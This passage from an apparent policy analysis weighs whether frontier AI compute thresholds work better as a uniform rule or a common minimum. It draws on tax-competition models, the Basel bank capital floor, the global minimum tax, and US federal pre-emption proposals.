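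The United States could also offer China access to chips, but it has recently tightened export controls, which makes that unlikely. Trump's proposed ban on American data centres abroad would make it harder to offer smaller countries computing power that the United States could later switch off.

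## Is a common minimum better than a single uniform threshold?

Countries that object to a uniform threshold might accept a common floor instead. For example, a floor of 10^26 FLOP would let a country set a stricter threshold of 10^25 but not a looser one of 10^27. Economists have closely studied the choice between floors and uniform rules in taxation, where governments compete by undercutting one another's rates.

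### Two countries and a border

Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, modelled two countries of different sizes whose residents can cross the border to shop where the tax is lower. In their model, competition leads the countries to set different tax rates. Imposing a uniform rate anywhere between those two makes the smaller country worse off, while setting a minimum rate anywhere in that range makes both countries better off.

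Suppose a small country has 1 million people, a large one has 4 million, and everyone buys one item a year. For every $1 by which one country's tax on the item exceeds the other's, 5% of its people shop across the border. Each government sets its tax to raise as much revenue as possible. Under the formulas in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices* (Yaşar, 2025), the small country then charges $10 and the large one $15.

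| Arrangement | Small country's tax | Large country's tax | Small country's revenue | Large country's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $10 | $15 | $20 million | $45 million |
| Uniform tax of $12 | $12 | $12 | $12 million | $48 million |
| Uniform tax of $15 | $15 | $15 | $15 million | $60 million |
| Minimum tax of $12 | $12 | $16 | $21.6 million | $51.2 million |
| Minimum tax of $15 | $15 | $17.50 | $22.5 million | $61.3 million |

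Under competition, a quarter of the large country's people shop in the small country, doubling its customers. Under a uniform tax, they shop at home. The small country loses revenue even if the uniform tax is $15, because it could have charged $15 under competition and chose $10 to earn more.

A minimum of $12 leads the large country to raise its own tax from $15 to $16. The small country is still cheaper, so it keeps many of its foreign customers and collects more from each. It would not have raised its tax to $12 on its own, because its revenue would have fallen to $19.2 million if the large country had stayed at $15.

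The small country's loss depends on the uniform tax being between the two competitive rates. A uniform tax above $20 would leave both countries better off than they are under competition. A minimum that high would have the same effect as a uniform tax, because the large country would not want to charge more than the minimum.

### More countries and different costs

In *Limits to Competition*, Agrawal (2024) extends the model to three jurisdictions and adds the option of two agreeing on a common tax while the third stays out. The table applies his formulas to one large jurisdiction and two small ones half its size.

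| Arrangement | Total revenue (competition = 100) |
|---|---|
| Uniform tax at the highest competitive rate | 118 |
| Minimum tax at the same rate | 124 |
| Agreement between the two small jurisdictions | 147 |
| Agreement between the large jurisdiction and one small one | 151 |

The partial agreements do best largely because their members may choose any rate, while Agrawal keeps the uniform and minimum taxes within the range that competition produced. If all three jurisdictions adopted the rate that the large jurisdiction and its partner choose, total revenue would be 172. Agrawal warns that if competition has made taxes too low, a policy based on them will also set taxes too low.

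Staying out of a partial agreement is also attractive. When the large jurisdiction and one small one agree, their combined revenue rises by 36%, while the outsider's rises by 93%. Agrawal finds that without side payments, dissimilar jurisdictions will form such an agreement only if their sizes are fairly close.

Kanbur and Keen's result is less clear-cut with three jurisdictions. Two small jurisdictions can both gain from a uniform tax near the top of the range, because each benefits when the other can no longer undercut it. A minimum set at the highest competitive rate also harms a jurisdiction that is less than about 29% of the size of each of the other two, because that jurisdiction loses more from departing shoppers than it gains.

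The evidence from real taxes is limited. Agrawal describes a simulation of wealth taxes in Spain, where Madrid had cut its tax to zero while other regions kept theirs. In the simulation, a minimum at the national default rate raised revenue everywhere, whereas a uniform tax at that rate lowered revenue in regions that had charged more. But the simulation assumed that the minimum would stop nearly all tax-driven moves between regions.

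Yaşar shows that the loser from a uniform tax need not be the small country. Suppose producers in the small country can make the item for $15 less. That country can then charge a $15 tax and still attract shoppers from the large country, which charges $10. The revenues swap, so the small country collects $45 million and the large one $20 million. A uniform tax of $15 would cut the large country's revenue to $15 million. The country that sets the lower tax under competition loses from a uniform tax, whatever its size.

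A high minimum can also do harm when costs differ between countries. Suppose a country of 1 million people is next to one of 10 million, and the small country's producers have costs $3 higher. Under competition, the small country charges $7 and earns $24.5 million. A minimum of $10 raises its revenue to $27.5 million, but a minimum of $15 reduces it to $22.5 million.

### From taxes to safety

The advantage of letting strict countries stay strict carries over to safety. Suppose again that countries A and B choose strictness levels of 8 and 2 when 10 and 4 would be best. These national levels cause a loss of 8, and the best uniform level, 7, causes a loss of 18. A floor of 4 raises B to its best level and leaves A at 8, so the loss is only 4. A floor of 7 would cause a loss of 13, which is better than uniformity but worse than no agreement. Countries that differ should therefore set a floor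 below the uniform level they would choose. If the countries are similar, the best floor may be high enough that both end up at it.

This calculation assumes that A does not react. In the tax models, a country raises its tax when its neighbour does. A might instead relax its safety rule, because B's stricter rule already gives it some protection. If A dropped from 8 to 6 when B rose to 4, the loss would be 16, twice as much as without the floor. Nobody has measured how governments adjust their frontier thresholds in response to one another.

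Every jurisdiction's protection against published models depends on the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, so a common minimum chosen to suit B would leave A exposed to whatever B's developers may release. The expected-harm estimates for cyberattacks suggest that regulators setting the minimum should pay particular attention to how developers release their models.

The small country's objection to uniformity is probably weaker for AI than for taxes. In the tax model, it loses foreign shoppers under a uniform rate. But lax AI rules attract few developers to a country if developers must follow the rules of their customers' countries, wherever the developers are based. A small country is more likely to object because of compliance costs or fear of falling behind.

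The tax models also leave out the main attraction of a uniform threshold, which is that a developer has to satisfy only one rule. With a floor of 10^26, a company selling in the EU and South Korea would still need to comply with both jurisdictions' rules.

### What happened to the floor for banks

Bank regulation has long had a common international minimum. In 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from leading economies, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, after weighting each asset for risk. Capital is the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Countries may require more, as Switzerland does for its largest banks.

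In 2006, the economists Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez modelled when countries would accept a common bank regulator. In their model, each country's rules affect the stability of banks elsewhere, so separate regulators set standards that are too low. A common regulator would set higher standards, but they would suit each country less well. Countries therefore accept one only when the spillovers outweigh the poor fit, which is most likely when their banking systems are similar. Countries gave up less under the Basel floor, since each kept its own regulator and could set stricter standards.

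The average capital ratio at major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though the agreement may not explain all of the increase. Many banks that met the minimum still failed or needed rescue in the 2008 crisis.

Part of the problem was measurement, because later versions of the rules let large banks estimate risk weights with their own models. For a bank with $100 billion of loans, an 8% minimum requires $4 billion of capital if the risk weight is 50%, but only $2 billion if the bank's model puts it at 25%. When the Basel Committee compared banks' estimates for the same assets in 2013, it found that the differences could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points.

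The committee cannot force governments to comply either. In 2014 it judged that the EU's rules fell materially short of the agreement, but it could not impose a penalty. A common minimum for AI would have the same weakness if each government, or each developer, chose its own way to count compute or run a capability test.

### A minimum tax that others can collect

The global minimum tax deals better with countries that refuse to comply. In October 2021, 136 countries and jurisdictions agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% on their profits in each place they operate. *The global minimum tax raises more revenues than you think* (Janeba and Schjelderup, 2023) explains that if a subsidiary's effective tax rate is below 15%, the group must pay the difference as a top-up, after a deduction for real activity such as staff and buildings.

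Suppose a subsidiary earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring the deduction, the group owes a top-up of $10 million. The low-tax country can collect this itself, but if it doesn't, the parent company's country can. Since the low rate no longer saves the company anything, even a reluctant country has a reason to meet the floor and keep the revenue.

Recent estimates put the extra revenue from the minimum tax at $150 billion to $220 billion a year, but they assume that governments don't change their behaviour. Janeba and Schjelderup show that governments could instead compete by offering companies lump-sum subsidies to locate in their country. If they do, the subsidies rise until they exactly cancel the revenue that high-tax countries gain from reduced profit shifting. Switzerland has considered measures such as research grants to offset the minimum tax.

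A safety floor is less vulnerable to subsidies because the tests still take place even if a government compensates its developers for their cost. Lax enforcement would be a more serious loophole, since a developer could then appear to meet the floor without doing the required testing.

The United States rejected the tax deal for its own companies and threatened retaliation. In January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the top-ups that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. A country can still charge a top-up on profits that an American company earns within its borders.

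Unlike the international rule, the American tax on foreign profits averages a company's taxes across countries. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country with no tax and $100 million in a country that charges 30%. Its average rate is 15%, so a 15% minimum based on the average would add nothing, while the international rule would add $15 million in the first country. The exemption also weakens the pressure on low-tax countries, because if one of them forgoes a top-up from an American company, no third country can collect it.

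Countries could build a similar top-up into an AI agreement. If a developer's home country did not test models to the common standard, any country where the developer sold them could require the tests and charge for them. The developer would then save nothing by basing itself there. This would work for models that companies sell, but a developer that published its weights and had no foreign customers could ignore it. An exemption for American companies would matter even more than it does for taxes, because so many frontier developers are American.

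### What counts as equivalent?

The exemption for American companies is a form of mutual recognition, since other countries accept American rules in place of their own. California, New York and Illinois have written a one-way version into their frontier AI laws. According to Morrison Foerster, a state agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and the state treats it as complying with state law while it does so. Breaking the federal standard would violate state law, so even federal guidance could become binding on developers that chose to follow it.

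California and New York let developers meet a federal standard in place of the state's own requirement, but only for incident reports. Illinois also allows this for safety frameworks and independent audits. The clauses cover only federal standards, so a developer would get no credit under them for having passed the EU's tests.

"Substantially equivalent" leaves state officials a lot of discretion. New York requires reports within 72 hours, but generally only for incidents that cause harm. Suppose a federal rule allowed 15 days but also covered near misses. If a developer had one harmful incident and eight near misses in a year, New York's rule would require one report within 72 hours, and the federal rule would require nine reports, each within 15 days. An official could reasonably call either rule stricter.

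If a state accepts a weaker standard as equivalent to its own, protection could fall without any change to state law. Suppose a federal audit checked only whether a developer had published a safety framework, and Illinois accepted it in place of its own audit. Developers would then have good reason to choose the federal audit. They would ignore an accepted standard that was stricter than the state's, so a state's mistakes about which standards are equivalent can only weaken protection.

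Such a mistake becomes more likely as more countries recognise one another's tests. If ten countries do so, and each has an independent 5% chance of having a weak test that the others wrongly accept, the chance of at least one such test is about 40%. If developers can choose where to take the test, all of them could use that one. A common minimum, with checks on how each country applies it, would reduce this danger.

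### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

The American dispute over pre-emption is largely about whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for the states. A floor would replace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. A ceiling would also stop states from adding stricter duties.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 for comment before its formal introduction (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support pre-emption, and that the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos prompted Trahan to join him.

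Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft used the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations but exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. Large developers would have needed an audit every six months by a federally licensed organisation. For three years, states could not have enforced laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models.

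In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's office promised a "uniform national standard" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

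The table applies the duties in the June draft to New York, first as a ceiling like the one in the July bill and then as a floor.

| | New York's law alone | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent audits of large developers | None | Every six months | Every six months |
| Developer with $20 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 | Basic report, incident reports | Probably none | Basic report, incident reports |
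| Could New York lower its threshold to 10^25? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

The ceiling would strengthen New York's protection on audits and weaken it on other matters. In a state with no frontier law, the ceiling and the floor would have the same effect at first, but only the floor would let the state add to the federal duties later.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes at the start of December. As of December 2026, the Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Congress has not passed the bill that grew out of it. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress,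 which improves the prospects of a floor.

Industry groups want a single rule. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports one trade association's estimate that pre-emption would benefit the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. The three frontier laws are nearly identical in scope and apply to few companies, so the benefit of replacing them would be much smaller.

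State legislators object that a freeze would stop them from responding to new dangers. Utah's Doug Fiefia told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he also thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The National Governors Association took a similar position in November (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). The association wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and states to keep their authority over how people use AI. This division fits the economic case for central rules where spillovers are large.

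Under a federal floor, someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective. New York requires faster reports but covers fewer incidents, so its law is hard to rank, as it is under the equivalence clauses. Congress could reduce this difficulty by comparing laws one duty at a time, so that a state kept its shorter deadline but had to accept the broader federal definition of an incident.

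The bargain between Obernolte and Trahan also shows why a common minimum may be harder to agree on than a uniform threshold. Companies that accept federal audits in return for one national rule get less from the deal if states can add to that rule. A similar problem could arise internationally if the United States agreed to a common threshold only on condition that the EU gave up its lower one.

### An international band from 10^26 to 10^27

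The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has proposed an international reference band for frontier models. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, summarises the plan. Countries would give extra scrutiny to systems trained at or above roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The rules would cover only cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Countries would review the band as algorithms improved.

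The article cites South Korea, the Great American AI Act and a Chinese framework as signs of agreement around 10^26. The Chinese number is unconfirmed, the American draft has not become law, and the article does not mention the EU's threshold of 10^25. If a model must meet both the compute and the capability condition, the band covers far fewer models than the EU's presumption does.

| Model | EU presumption | Band applied from 10^26 | Band applied from 10^27 |
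|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP by a speculative estimate | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as capable as last year's best model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, well beyond all earlier models | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP, well beyond all earlier models | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Even without the capability condition, the band would exclude just over half of the models forecast to exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Most of the excluded models would come from companies some way behind the leaders.

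The capability condition may leave out a larger number of dangerous models than the compute numbers do. A company that matches last year's best model has not gone beyond the state of the art, however dangerous that model was. The condition therefore leaves out most leading open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by several months. A country could follow the proposal exactly and still let its developers release these models without extra scrutiny.

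A band would also let countries choose different thresholds. If one chose 10^26 and another 10^27, their thresholds would differ by a factor of ten, as the EU's and California's do now. To set a floor, the parties would have to specify the highest threshold a country may use. If they chose 10^27, every existing compute threshold would already comply, and the agreement would change the law only in countries without one, such as the UK and Japan. A floor of 10^26 would demand more of those countries but would still require nothing new of the five jurisdictions that have thresholds.

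The article calls the band an "international anchor" and says it should not become a licence for sweeping regulation. It does not say whether a country could set its threshold below 10^26. If countries could not, the band would limit how strict they could be, and the EU would have to raise its threshold at least tenfold. The standard deviation rule suggests that an efficient common threshold would be about 1.6 × 10^25 or lower, so 10^26 would be at least six times too high.

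Even as a minimum, the band could indirectly weaken the EU's rule. The Commission can raise its threshold without a new law, and companies could cite an international standard ten times higher as a reason to do so. The parties could make this less likely by stating in the agreement that the band is a minimum and that stricter thresholds are legitimate.

The article's proposal for incident reports would add more. It suggests reporting within about 72 hours and a shared definition of an incident that includes the theft of a model's weights, apparently even if no one is hurt. As a common minimum, that definition would strengthen all three American state laws, whatever compute threshold the countries chose.
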